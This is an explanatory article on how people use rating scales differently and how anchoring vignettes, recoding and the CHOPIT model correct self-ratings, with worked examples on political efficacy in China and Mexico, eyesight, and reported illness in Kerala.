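# Differences in how people use rating scales, and how anchoring vignettes correct for them

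## How people turn a judgement into a number

Scale-use heterogeneity means that people give different numbers, or pick different categories, for the same underlying level of what they are rating. For example, one patient may rate their pain a 4 while another in the same pain rates it a 7, and two citizens with equally little influence on their government may answer "little say" and "some say". Economists, political scientists, health researchers and marketers all use such ratings, and many treat them as if everyone used the scale the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) note in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* that most research on happiness and life satisfaction makes this assumption without stating it.

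If people use a rating scale differently, comparisons between them can be wrong, sometimes so wrong that the worse-off group appears better off. Survey researchers have developed several corrections. The best known uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. All the corrections start from a simple model of how people turn a judgement into an answer.

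### The latent level and the reporting function

The latent level, w, is the amount of the thing being rated, such as how satisfied a person is with their life, how much pain they are in, or how much they like a film. Researchers never observe w, only the person's report, r. A person's reporting function is the rule that turns their w into r. Benjamin and colleagues take the term from the economist Andrew Oswald, who used it in 2008. They suggest that culture, personality, past experience and the labels on the scale may all shape a person's reporting function.

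Psychologists who study perception can estimate a person's reporting function for something like loudness, because they control the volume and can record the rating the person gives. Oswald argued that researchers can't do this for happiness. No instrument measures happiness separately from the rating, so the reporting function is unknown, and without it researchers can't work out how happy someone is from their rating.

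Suppose we knew Ana's and Ben's actual levels of life satisfaction, which they each rate from 0 to 10. Ana reports her level, w, as it is, so her rating is r = w. Ben's rating is r = 2 + 0.5w, so he gives a 2 when his level is 0, and his rating rises by half a point for each one-point rise in his level.

| True level (w) | Ana reports | Ben reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
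| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 |

Now suppose Ana's true level is 6 and Ben's is 7. Ana reports 6 and Ben reports 5.5, so Ana appears more satisfied from the raw ratings, although Ben is. With Ana at 6, the same error occurs whenever Ben's true level is between 6 and 8, because his rating, 2 + 0.5w, stays below 6 until w reaches 8. Near the bottom of the scale, Ben can appear more satisfied than Ana when he is less so. At level 2 he reports 3, which is higher than Ana's rating at level 2.5.

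In Ben's rule, the 2 is a shift, which raises all his ratings by the same amount. The 0.5 is a stretch, which sets how much his rating changes when his level changes. Because it is below 1, it squeezes his ratings into the range from 2 to 7. Benjamin and colleagues estimate a shifter and a stretcher for each respondent, relative to the average respondent. Ben's and Ana's rules cross at level 4. Above that level, Ben reports a lower number than Ana despite his upward shift, because his stretch is smaller.

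Most surveys offer only a few categories, so the reporting function rises in steps. A threshold is the latent level at which a person moves from one category to the next. Suppose Ana and Ben can answer only in whole numbers and round to the nearest one. Ana moves from 5 to 6 at level 5.5, but Ben does so only at level 7. Ben's thresholds are two points apart, compared with one point for Ana's. A pure shift moves all the thresholds by the same amount, while a stretch changes the gaps between them.

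King, Murray and colleagues (2004) use age to explain thresholds in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, the article that set out the vignette method. Imagine a survey that offers only the answers "child", "young adult", "middle-aged" and "elderly". In a country where people die young, respondents might call anyone over 40 "elderly", while respondents in the United States would reserve the word for people a good deal older. A 45-year-old would then be "elderly" in one country and "middle-aged" in the other. A researcher who had only these answers could easily misjudge which country has the older population.

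### Where the term "differential item functioning" comes from

Survey researchers often call this problem differential item functioning, or DIF, a term from educational testing. A test question has DIF if equally able people have unequal chances of answering it correctly. Differences in test performance between racial groups prompted much of the early research, and King and colleagues recount that specialists adopted the term to replace "item bias", which had become politically charged. Testing specialists also make a distinction similar to the one between shift and stretch. DIF is uniform if an item favours one group equally at every level of ability. It is nonuniform if the advantage grows, shrinks or switches to the other group, as it does between Ana and Ben at level 4.

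Testers can find and remove a faulty item more easily than survey researchers can. A test has an answer key and usually many other questions, so a tester can match people on their total score, check whether they still differ on one item, and drop the item if they do. A question about life satisfaction has no right answer and often stands alone, and dropping it would mean giving up what the researcher wanted to measure. Even with several questions on the same topic, this matching method is shaky. King and colleagues object that it assumes the other questions are free of differential item functioning on average, then assumes the same of a different set when checking the next question, which is inconsistent.

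The differential item functioning (DIF) that anchoring vignettes are meant to correct is also narrower than what the term means in testing. It covers differences in how people interpret the response categories, such as what they count as "a lot of say", but not differences in how they understand the wording of the question.

### Other reasons why two ratings differ

Random error is the easiest to tell apart from scale use because it cancels out over many answers. King and colleagues distinguish a person's actual level, the level they perceive, and the level they report. In their model, people perceive their level correctly on average, but with some noise, and then apply their thresholds to that perception to choose an answer. The noise might lead Ana to report 6 today and 7 tomorrow although nothing has changed, whereas Ben's thresholds distort his answers in the same way every time.

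People may also understand the question differently. If Ana takes "life satisfaction" to be mostly about family and Ben takes it to be mostly about work, they are rating different things, and rescaling Ben's number won't make it an answer to Ana's question. Benjamin and colleagues distinguish this from differences in scale use by noting that people who differ only in scale use would put any set of situations in the same order, whatever numbers they gave them. Their correction assumes that respondents agree on the order, which they concede may not hold for something as broad as life satisfaction, where people can weigh the parts of a life differently. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow question, such as how good one's memory is.

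Ana and Ben may also answer differently because their lives differ or, if they are rating the same film, because their tastes do. The survey is meant to measure these real differences, but crude corrections tend to remove some of them. One simple correction is to standardise each person's answers by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their spread. This removes shift and stretch. But someone who gives high marks to their health, job and marriage may just be doing well in all three, and standardising removes that too. Benjamin and colleagues make this objection to any method that infers scale use from the same answers it then corrects.

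### Response styles

Psychologists and marketing researchers have instead studied response styles, which are habits of answering that appear whatever the question is about. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) lists eight, though most research concerns four. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree or to give high ratings, and disacquiescence is its opposite. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle.

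Acquiescence is an upward shift, and disacquiescence is a downward one. Extreme responding is a stretch above 1, and midpoint responding is a stretch below 1. By these definitions, Ben is mainly a midpoint responder. He has an upward shift of 2 only because the formula measures shift from the bottom of the scale. At the middle, level 5, he reports 4.5, half a point below Ana.

In *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles*, Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025) write that acquiescence can raise the average on positively worded questions and reduce the variance, while extreme responding generally increases variance and midpoint responding reduces it. They also note that researchers sometimes model extreme and midpoint responding as two ends of one dimension and sometimes as separate habits. Researchers who give each person a single stretch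 number are assuming one dimension. A single stretch number can't describe somebody who ticks only 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, because that person has both habits.

Some researchers use the term "response style" more narrowly. *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* counts a mapping from opinion to scale as a response style only if it isn't a straight line. By that definition Ben has no response style, even though his ratings are in the wrong order relative to Ana's.

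Response styles can also create a correlation between questions that have little to do with each other. Someone who agrees with most statements will score high on both, and enough such people in a sample will produce a correlation. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study by Baumgartner and Steenkamp in which health consciousness correlated with ethnocentrism at 0.28. Once the researchers controlled for response styles, the correlation fell to 0.02. Even the correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness, which one would expect to be real, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

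A reporting function depends partly on the circumstances of the survey, so Ben may use a different rule on the telephone than at his computer. In the studies that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review, people acquiesced more and chose extreme responses more in telephone surveys than in paper or web questionnaires, and people who answered in a second language used the midpoint more.

### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

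Near the start of their article, King and colleagues quote a famous case of a reversed ranking from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Health*, an editorial for The BMJ, Sen (2002) compared life expectancy and reported illness across Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest life expectancy in India, about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. States with low life expectancy and poor schools and clinics, such as Bihar, had the lowest rates. Americans reported more illness than people in Kerala when the two were compared disease by disease. Ranking health by these self-reports would put Bihar first, Kerala second and the United States last.

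Sen's illness figures were already old, from the mid-1970s for India and the mid-1980s for the United States, but the gap between Kerala and Bihar has lasted. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* (Bramhankar, Dhar and Sharma, 2024) analyses a national survey from 2018. Kerala had 294 reports of illness in the previous fifteen days per thousand people, against 79 in India as a whole. Bihar's figures add up to about 25, which is no longer the lowest, since Manipur had 19.

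This may not be a difference in scale use in the strict sense. Sen's own explanation was that people with more schooling and better health services are better at recognising their illnesses, while people without them may mistake a treatable condition for a natural state of being. One could describe this as a difference in threshold, the amount of discomfort it takes before a person says they are ill. But if people in Bihar do not notice their illnesses at all, the error lies between their actual and perceived health. King and colleagues assume in their model that people perceive their actual level correctly on average, so correcting for scale use would not reveal the unnoticed illnesses.

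Part of the gap may also be real. Non-communicable diseases made up 177 of Kerala's 294 reports, and a long-lived population will have more of those. Age can't explain all of the gap, since Sen says that Kerala's excess held within age groups. The figures on schooling don't fit neatly with his explanation. Across India in 2018, Bramhankar and colleagues found 107 reports per thousand among illiterate people and 64 among those with secondary schooling. One would expect the opposite if education made people notice more illness, although these rates do not adjust for age. Wealth fits better, since the richest households reported more than twice as much illness as the poorest. The case is therefore good evidence that self-reports can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence that thresholds alone caused the reversal.

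### Larger samples and clearer labels

Asking more people does not solve the problem, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the error caused by differences in how people use the scale. Suppose a country of Anas has an average happiness level of 6 and a country of Bens has an average of 7, but their average ratings are 6 and 5.5. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28 with 100 respondents from each country, and a researcher might begin to suspect that the Anas are happier. With 10,000 from each, it is about 0.03, and the researcher will be quite sure, even though the Bens are actually happier by a full point.

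A larger sample helps if both countries contain the same mix of Anas and Bens, and if scale use is unrelated to how satisfied people are. The different rules then average out to the same rule in each country, and the countries stay in the right order. Researchers cannot count on this, because scale use varies with traits they want to compare people by. Benjamin and colleagues found links with age, income and education, among others. Following the same people over time and subtracting each person's average removes a constant shift, but not the stretch or any change in how a person uses the scale.

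The oldest remedy is to put words on the ends of the scale, such as "strongly disagree" or "highest level possible". King and colleagues say this helps but is often insufficient. Respondents still have to decide what the words mean, and the words define only the ends. Someone with the rule r = w²/10 gives the same answers as Ana at levels 0 and 10 but reports 4.9 at level 7. Asking respondents to define the ends themselves, such as by naming their most liberal and most conservative friends, makes the answers depend on whom they happen to know. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe research in which labelling every category reduced extreme responding but increased the surplus of agreement over disagreement.

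Another option is to ask people to compare things instead of rating them. Ben's rule always gives a higher number to a higher level, so his shift and stretch don't affect which of two films he prefers. Developers of AI systems collect both scalar ratings, in which a person gives one answer a number on its own, and pairwise comparisons, in which the person picks the better of two answers. They can use either to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs, and then train the system towards higher scores. But a single comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was, and for many survey questions nobody can make the comparison. Ana has never lived Ben's life, so she cannot say which of them is more satisfied. She can only rate her own satisfaction, and the researcher has to learn her reporting function from something else she rates.

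## Anchoring vignettes and the recoding of self-ratings

When Ana and Ben rate how satisfied the person in an anchoring vignette is, they are both rating the same life. Apart from random error, any difference between their ratings must therefore come from how they use the scale. King and colleagues built their correction on this idea.

### The argument and its two premises

A self-rating depends on the respondent's actual level and on how they use the scale, while a vignette rating depends only on how they use the scale, because the level in the vignette is the same for everyone. Researchers can therefore estimate scale use from the vignette ratings and remove it from the self-rating. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a list of frequently asked questions by the method's developers, expresses this as (DIF + A) − DIF = A, where DIF is the effect of scale use, A is the actual level, and random error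 is left out.

People also use the scale differently when they rate vignettes, and the correction depends on this. If Ben squeezed his ratings when he judged himself but not when he judged others, researchers could not detect the squeeze from his vignette ratings.

The first premise, response consistency, is that each respondent uses the answer categories the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. King and colleagues give the example of people who feel inferior to those in the vignettes and require more influence of themselves than of others before choosing "a lot of say." Their vignette ratings would look normal, so the correction would leave their self-ratings too low.

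The second premise is vignette equivalence, which means all respondents see the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. While preparing questions on health, King and colleagues considered describing somebody who can run 20 kilometres. Some people they interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, perhaps even mentally ill, so they would have rated the runner as less healthy than a person who could manage only 5 kilometres.

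The correction can still help if response consistency holds only roughly. Suppose Ben's scale use lowers his self-rating by 1.5 points but his vignette ratings by only 1 point. The correction then reduces the error from 1.5 points to 0.5. If his scale use instead raised his vignette ratings by 1 point, the correction would increase the error to 2.5 points. The correction reduces the error if the two distortions go in the same direction and the one in the vignettes is less than twice as large as the one in the self-rating. The developers expect this to be the normal case because the same person, with the same biases, answers both questions, which is a plausible argument rather than an empirical finding.

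Anchoring vignettes don't work in educational testing, even though the term "differential item functioning" comes from that field. A vignette for a test would have to be a question on which all test takers had identical knowledge, and nobody can write such a question.

### Five people without clean water

King and colleagues' main example is political efficacy, which is how much say people have in getting the government to deal with issues that interest them. They wrote five vignettes about people who lack clean drinking water, listed here from the most say to the least:

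- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and looks set to win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties before an election.
- Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition party that has promised to help, because the government is certain to win.
- Toshiro's local leaders could do something, but they have said that industrial development comes first.
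- Moses can't vote, feels that no one in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

Respondents rate how much say each person in the vignettes has, and how much they themselves have, as "no say at all" (1), "little say" (2), "some say" (3), "a lot of say" (4) or "unlimited say" (5). The vignettes also define what the researchers are measuring. These five vignettes concern influence through elections and parties, so measuring influence through personal connections would need a separate set.

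The person in a vignette should seem like the respondent in everything except the level being rated, so that the respondent applies the same standards to both. King and colleagues change the names to suit the respondent's culture and sex where they can. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises against asking respondents to imagine themselves in the situation. In the developers' experience, people in many cultures answer superstitiously or too optimistically when the imagined misfortune is their own, and their answers are less stable when researchers ask again.

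### Recoding two respondents by hand

The simplest correction replaces a self-rating with its position among the respondent's own vignette ratings. Let y be the self-rating and z1, z2, …, zJ the ratings of J vignettes, from the lowest level to the highest. If the respondent puts the vignettes in the expected order without ties, the corrected value C is:

- 1 if y is below z1
- 2 if y equals z1
- 3 if y is between z1 and z2
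- 4 if y equals z2, and so on, up to 2J + 1 if y is above zJ

Each vignette adds two categories, one for self-ratings that match it and one for those in the gap above it. One more category covers self-ratings below the lowest vignette. Two vignettes therefore give five categories, and the five clean-water vignettes give eleven.

Suppose Carla and Dan rate only Moses, Jane and themselves.

| | Moses (z1) | Jane (z2) | Self (y) | C |
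|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Dan | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Carla rates herself higher than Dan does, reporting "some say" to his "little say". But Carla rates even Moses as having "a lot of say", which places her below him, while Dan places himself above Moses and below Jane. If both premises hold and we ignore random error, Dan therefore has more say than Carla.

Even values of C are less precise. If Carla had given both herself and Moses a 3, her C would be 2, but she might still have somewhat more or less say than Moses, because "some say" covers a range of levels.

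This recoding works whether people shift, stretch or bend the scale, as long as they never give a lower rating to a higher level. But the recoded values give only an order, so the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 3 to 4.

### Two vignettes on a continuous scale

If respondents can give any number and their reporting functions are straight lines, two vignettes are enough to recover distances as well. King and colleagues show this with a simplified model that leaves out random error. Write the self-rating as y = a + bμ, where a is the respondent's shift, b is their stretch and μ is their actual level. By response consistency, the same a and b apply to the vignettes, so z1 = a + bθ1 and z2 = a + bθ2. By vignette equivalence, the levels θ1 and θ2 are the same for everyone. The units are arbitrary, so we can set θ1 to 0 and θ2 to 1. Then z1 = a and z2 − z1 = b, which gives

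μ = (y − z1) / (z2 − z1)

Suppose Ana's true level is 6 and Ben's is 7. Ana reports levels as they are, while Ben reports a true level of w as 2 + 0.5w. Both rate two vignettes, one at true level 2 and the other at true level 8.

| | Lower vignette (z1) | Upper vignette (z2) | Self (y) | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 6 | (6 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.67 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 5.5 | (5.5 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 0.83 |

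The raw ratings put Ana ahead, but the corrected values put Ben ahead, which is the true order. Each corrected value is a fraction of the distance between the vignettes, which lie at 2 and 8. Ana's value of two-thirds corresponds to a level of 6, and Ben's value of five-sixths to a level of 7, so the formula has recovered both levels exactly. A real researcher would not know where the vignettes lie, but could still compare Ana and Ben in units of the distance between the vignettes.

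King and colleagues adapted this approach from a 1977 model by the political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey, who corrected voters' descriptions of their own politics using where the same voters placed the candidates. Candidates are imperfect anchors because a skilled politician may give different voters different impressions. Researchers have more control over vignettes because they write them.

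The formula is sensitive to small errors when someone uses a narrow part of the scale. If Ben has to answer in whole numbers, his 5.5 becomes a 6 and his corrected value rises from 0.83 to 1, which puts him at level 8 instead of 7. The same half-point change in Ana's self-rating would move her by half a level. The formula is also accurate only if ratings rise in a straight line with the level being rated. Someone at level 7 who follows the curved rule r = w²/10 would rate the vignettes 0.4 and 6.4 and themselves 4.9. Their corrected value would be 0.75, which corresponds to level 6.5 instead of 7.

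Recoding avoids the straight-line assumption, but with these two vignettes it would not separate Ana from Ben. Both rate themselves between the two vignettes, so both get a C of 3. A third vignette at level 6.5 would separate them, because Ana would rate it 6.5, above her self-rating, and Ben would rate it 5.25, below his. How much a researcher learns from recoding therefore depends on where the vignettes are placed.

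### China and Mexico

King and colleagues tried the recoding on surveys completed in June 2002 for the World Health Organization, with 430 respondents from two provinces of China and 551 from three provinces of Mexico. These surveys were pretests for later national ones, in provinces that the researchers chose as roughly representative of each country.

The Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after recoding. 40% of the Chinese respondents had a C of 1, the bottom of the corrected scale, because they had rated their own say below that of Moses, a vignette character who can't vote and suffers in silence.

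No direct measure of political efficacy exists, so King and colleagues checked the corrected values against recent history. Mexican voters had just removed the ruling party, the PRI, in an election that observers widely declared free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. This is good evidence that the raw answers ranked the two countries in the wrong order and that the correction fixed the ranking. It does not show that the corrected gap is the right size, or that the 40% is accurate. King and colleagues took the 40% as a reason to question claims about progress in China's local elections, but one vignette in two provinces is limited evidence for that.

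Vignette equivalence is also open to doubt here because three of the five vignettes involve an opposition or competing parties, which respondents in China and Mexico might picture quite differently. When King and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings, the five vignettes came out in the intended order, so gross misunderstanding seems unlikely. But people in both countries could agree on the order and still see different levels in the same vignette.

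King and colleagues had something closer to a gold standard for eyesight. They asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had in recognising someone across a road. A random half answered vignettes, and a random half took an eye-chart test. The test result is the distance at which a person with normal vision sees only as well as the respondent does at 6 metres. The average was 10.8 metres in China and 8.0 in Slovakia, so the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse. The uncorrected self-ratings showed no detectable difference. When King and colleagues corrected the ratings with a threshold model, which estimates where each respondent's categories begin and end, the Chinese respondents again had worse eyesight, by 0.46 standard deviations.

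*Anchoring Vignettes* later overstated this result, saying that the raw self-ratings ranked the two countries in the wrong order, but the original article reports no significant difference between them. The eye chart is still a better check than the political example, because the researchers measured vision instead of inferring the answer from history. But it confirms only the direction of the corrected difference between the countries, because the eye chart and the corrected ratings use different units.

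### What ties and misordered vignettes cost

The recoding rule assumes that respondents rate the vignettes in the expected order without ties, and many do not. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for handling these answers. With two vignettes and a self-rating, thirteen arrangements are possible. Nine of them still give a single value of C. The other four give only a range:

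| Arrangement of ratings | Possible values of C |
|---|---|
| Self, lower and upper vignette all equal | 2 to 4 |
| Vignettes reversed, self equal to the upper vignette | 1 to 4 |
| Vignettes reversed, self between them | 1 to 5 |
| Vignettes reversed, self equal to the lower vignette | 2 to 5 |

The range runs from the lowest to the highest value of C among the conditions in the recoding rule that are true for the respondent. Suppose someone gives Jane a 2, themselves a 3 and Moses a 4. They are below Moses, which means a C of 1, and above Jane, which means a C of 5. The range covers the whole scale, so the vignettes have added no information about this person. If the same person had rated themselves 1, below both vignettes, their C would be 1 despite the reversal. Ties and reversals turn C into a range only when the self-rating falls on or between the vignettes involved.

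*anchors*, an article by Wand, King and Lau on software for the method, shows how common ties and reversals can be. It uses 3,500 people's answers about how free they are to express themselves without fear of government reprisal. The six vignettes run from Kay, who often criticises the government in newspapers, to Sonny, who never says a word about it even at home. With only five answer categories, everyone has to give at least two vignettes the same rating, but 233 people gave all six the same rating. Of the other 3,267, only 773 never rated a pair of vignettes in the reverse of the expected order.

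Two pairs of vignettes accounted for many of the reversals. The researchers meant Kay to be freer than Michael, who speaks his mind although he knows that criticism is frowned upon. But 32% of respondents rated Michael as freer, 24% rated Kay as freer, and 44% rated them the same. Respondents also tended to reverse Connie and Vito, who both keep quiet because they know of arrests. When Wand and colleagues swapped both pairs to match the more common view, the number of respondents without a reversal rose from 773 to 1,246, but most still had at least one pair in the wrong order.

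Researchers can order the vignettes by their own judgement or by the respondents' consensus, but they have to use the same order for everybody. If respondents in one language reverse a pair that others do not, the translation may be faulty.

To plot the distribution of C, researchers must also decide where to put people with a range. In 2004, King and colleagues divided each person equally among the possible values, so someone with the range 2 to 4 counted as a third of a person at 2, 3 and 4. King (2007), in the lecture slides *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*, calls this "wrong, but simple". This method can make the distribution look flatter than it is. Leaving these people out is no safer unless they are a random subset of the sample, and people who struggle with the vignettes may well differ from those who don't.

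King and Wand's alternative, the censored ordered probit, is a statistical model that uses traits such as age, sex and education to estimate the probability of each value in a person's range. If people with similar traits mostly have a C of 2, a person with the range 2 to 4 counts mostly towards 2. The model never assigns anyone a value outside their range and doesn't change single values, so the results depend less on it when fewer people have ranges and when those ranges are narrow.

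### Choosing informative vignettes

A vignette is useful if it separates respondents from one another. The developers' example of a useless one is a person who can run 500 miles in a day, since nearly everyone would place themselves below that. King and Wand measure how well a set of vignettes separates people by its entropy,

H = −Σ pj ln pj

where pj is the share of respondents with C = j. Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same value of C, and it reaches its maximum, ln(2J + 1), if people are spread evenly over all the categories. To account for ties and reversals, King and Wand calculate a minimum entropy. They assign the people with ranges to whichever values within those ranges make the whole sample bunch together most. Among sets with the same number of vignettes, they prefer the one with the highest minimum, because it separates people best in this worst case.

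Wand and colleagues report figures for some of the political freedom vignettes, including one in which Bob writes letters to newspapers but is careful not to use his real name.

| Vignettes used | Minimum entropy | People with a range |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, Kay, Bob, Sonny | 1.902 | 1,013 |
| Kay, Bob, Sonny | 1.845 | 532 |
| Bob, Sonny | 1.489 | 425 |
| Bob | 1.044 | 0 |
| Michael, Kay | 0.920 | 684 |

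Dropping Michael from the set of four vignettes reduces minimum entropy by only 3% and nearly halves the number of people whose recoded self-rating is a range rather than a single value. Michael and Kay together are less informative than Bob alone, because respondents so often rate the two the same or put them in reverse order. Extra vignettes therefore lengthen the survey and can also make the recoding less informative.

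Fewer vignettes can also make the results depend less on how researchers treat the ranges. When Wand and colleagues compared respondents in East Asia and Oceania using all six vignettes, the distributions of C varied considerably with the treatment. With only Kay, Bob and Sonny, all the treatments except the worst-case assignment gave nearly the same results. But entropy only measures how far respondents spread out, so a vignette could score well even if people in two countries understand it differently.

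King and colleagues typically used five to seven vignettes in their early surveys, but found that the first two or three provided much of the benefit if those vignettes were close to people's self-ratings. Showing vignettes as pictures may also reduce ties. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022) describes an experiment in which respondents distinguished three levels of health better, and finished much faster, with images than with text. Differences in how groups interpreted the vignettes remained a problem with both formats.

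### Whether to ask the vignettes first

In 2004, King and colleagues recommended asking for the self-rating first and then presenting the vignettes in random order, to stop people from falling back on simple rules such as putting one vignette in each category. The developers repeated the advice in *Anchoring Vignettes* in July 2009 and explained why the self-rating should come first. Vignettes shown before it would influence the self-rating, and their effect would depend on their order. Ideally, respondents would keep the whole set in mind while rating themselves, but most people can't.

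A year later, King himself helped to overturn this advice. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, randomly varied the order of the questions in a national telephone survey and a separate online survey. When people got the vignettes before rating themselves, their definitions of the response scale were more alike. Hopkins and King concluded that the vignettes help to communicate what the question means, so this influence on self-ratings is not a bias to avoid.

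The experiments are stronger evidence than the developers' reasoning and experience, on which the earlier advice was based. But if vignettes change how people rate themselves, self-ratings given after them are not comparable with those from a survey that had no vignettes or used different ones. A researcher continuing an old series of self-ratings therefore has good reason to keep asking for the self-rating first.

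Hopkins and King also tested a single question that asked respondents to compare themselves directly with a vignette instead of rating both. The answers were inconsistent and considerably less informative. King and colleagues had a similar problem in 2004 when they asked people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation, partly because respondents found it hard to remember and assess all the vignettes at once.

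## Modelling each respondent's category boundaries

Recoding requires every respondent to rate the vignettes, and ties and reversals turn many corrected values into ranges. King and colleagues therefore also developed a statistical model that estimates respondents' thresholds from characteristics such as age, sex and country. Researchers call it CHOPIT, short for compound hierarchical ordered probit, or HOPIT. According to *Anchoring vignettes and self-assessed ratings*, a 2014 conference abstract, most studies that use vignettes to examine scale use have adopted it.

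### Different thresholds at the same level

CHOPIT extends ordered probit, the standard model for answers in ordered categories. Ordered probit assumes that people's levels are normally distributed around an average that depends on their characteristics. It also assumes that everyone has the same thresholds, which can cause large errors.

Suppose two groups rate their life satisfaction, and the levels people perceive are normally distributed in both groups with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. People in group A choose the top category if their level is above 0, while people in group B choose it only if their level is above 1. The share who choose the top category is 1 − Φ(τ − 0.5), where τ is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Both groups also rate a vignette whose actual level is 0, which they perceive with the same amount of noise.

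| | Mean level | Top threshold | Rate themselves in the top category | Rate the vignette in the top category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 50% |
| Group B | 0.5 | 1 | 31% | 16% |

A researcher who assumes that both groups have a threshold of 0 would infer a mean of 0.5 from the 69% and −0.5 from the 31%. Group A would appear one standard deviation more satisfied, although the two groups are equally satisfied.

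The error can be seen in the vignette ratings. In a normal distribution, shares of 50% and 16% for the same vignette correspond to thresholds one standard deviation apart. Subtracting this gap from the apparent difference in satisfaction leaves no difference.

### The equations for self-ratings and vignettes

CHOPIT makes the same correction for many characteristics and categories at once. For respondent i, the self-rating part is:

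- Actual level: μᵢ = Xᵢβ
- Perceived level: Yᵢ* = μᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1
- First threshold: τᵢ₁ = Vᵢγ₁
- Each later threshold: τᵢₖ = τᵢ₍ₖ₋₁₎ + exp(Vᵢγₖ)

X contains the characteristics that may affect the level, and β gives the effect of each one. V contains the characteristics that may affect the thresholds, often the same ones as in X, and the γs are their effects. The exponential is always positive, so each threshold is higher than the one before. The respondent chooses category k if their perceived level is between thresholds k − 1 and k.

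The vignette part has one new equation, for how respondent i perceives vignette j:

- Perceived level of the vignette: Zᵢⱼ* = θⱼ + νᵢⱼ, where νᵢⱼ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The respondent then turns Z* into a rating using the thresholds defined above. Under response consistency, the same γs apply to self-ratings and vignettes. Under vignette equivalence, the actual level in the vignette, θⱼ, is the same for every respondent, so it has no subscript i.

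King and colleagues used this model to compare how much say people in China and Mexico have in government. Putting their estimates into the equations for a 40-year-old woman with eight years of schooling gives the following:

| | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual level | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" | 0.55 | −0.51 |
| Threshold between "little say" and "some say" | 1.23 | 0.07 |
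| Threshold between "some say" and "a lot of say" | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| Threshold between "a lot of say" and "unlimited say" | 2.10 | 1.42 |

The Mexican woman has the higher level, but she has a 24% chance of answering "some say" or more, compared with 53% for the Chinese woman. If the Chinese woman used the Mexican thresholds, her chance would be 14%.

After controlling for age, sex and education, ordinary ordered probit placed the Chinese respondents 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexican ones, whereas CHOPIT placed them 0.36 below. The estimated effect of education was 0.020 in both models, so the correction did not change a comparison that depended little on differences in thresholds.

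### Why self-ratings alone cannot separate levels from thresholds

Suppose the same characteristics affect levels and thresholds, so that V = X. The chance that someone chooses any category above the lowest is then

Φ(μᵢ − τᵢ₁) = Φ(Xᵢβ − Xᵢγ₁) = Φ(Xᵢ(β − γ₁))

The self-ratings therefore identify only the difference between β and γ₁. In King and colleagues' estimates, being in China has an effect of −0.364 on the level and −1.059 on the first threshold, a difference of 0.695. The model would fit the self-ratings equally well if being in China raised the level by 0.695 and left the first threshold unchanged, or lowered the first threshold by 0.695 and left the level unchanged. The later thresholds don't help separate the two effects, because the model builds each later threshold on the first.

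King and colleagues describe the two effects as "dubiously identified" without vignettes, because only nonlinearities in the thresholds separate them. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2007), in *Vignettes and self-reports of work disability in the United States*, go further and say that self-ratings identify only the difference between the effects. They are right about the equations above, where the first threshold is a straight-line function of the characteristics. If a researcher made it a curve instead, software might produce separate estimates of β and γ₁. But those estimates would depend on the chosen curve, and the survey provides no independent evidence about its shape.

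With a vignette, the corresponding chance is

Φ((θⱼ − Xᵢγ₁) / σ)

β doesn't appear here, so if people with different characteristics rate the same vignette differently, the model attributes the difference to their thresholds. Once it has γ₁ from the vignettes and β − γ₁ from the self-ratings, it can work out β.

The vignette ratings and self-ratings can have different amounts of noise. The distance between two thresholds is the same for both kinds of rating, so the model can estimate σ by comparing how large that distance appears in each. For the clean-water vignettes, the estimate was about 0.79.

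One vignette is enough in principle, but it must be near the thresholds. In the example with groups A and B, 69% of group A and 31% of group B would put a vignette at level 0.5 in the top category. At level 3, the shares would be 99.9% and 97.7%, and a researcher would need a very large sample to estimate the thresholds from such a small difference. King and colleagues therefore say that the ideal vignette lies between the thresholds of the groups being compared.

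### What the model gains over recoding

CHOPIT links self-ratings to vignette ratings through shared respondent characteristics, so the two sets of ratings can come from different people. King and colleagues suggest writing four vignettes and giving each to a quarter of the respondents, which adds only one question per person. Researchers could also include vignettes only in a pretest or in some waves of a repeated survey. If a survey has several questions about the same concept, vignettes for one question are enough to correct the answers to all of them.

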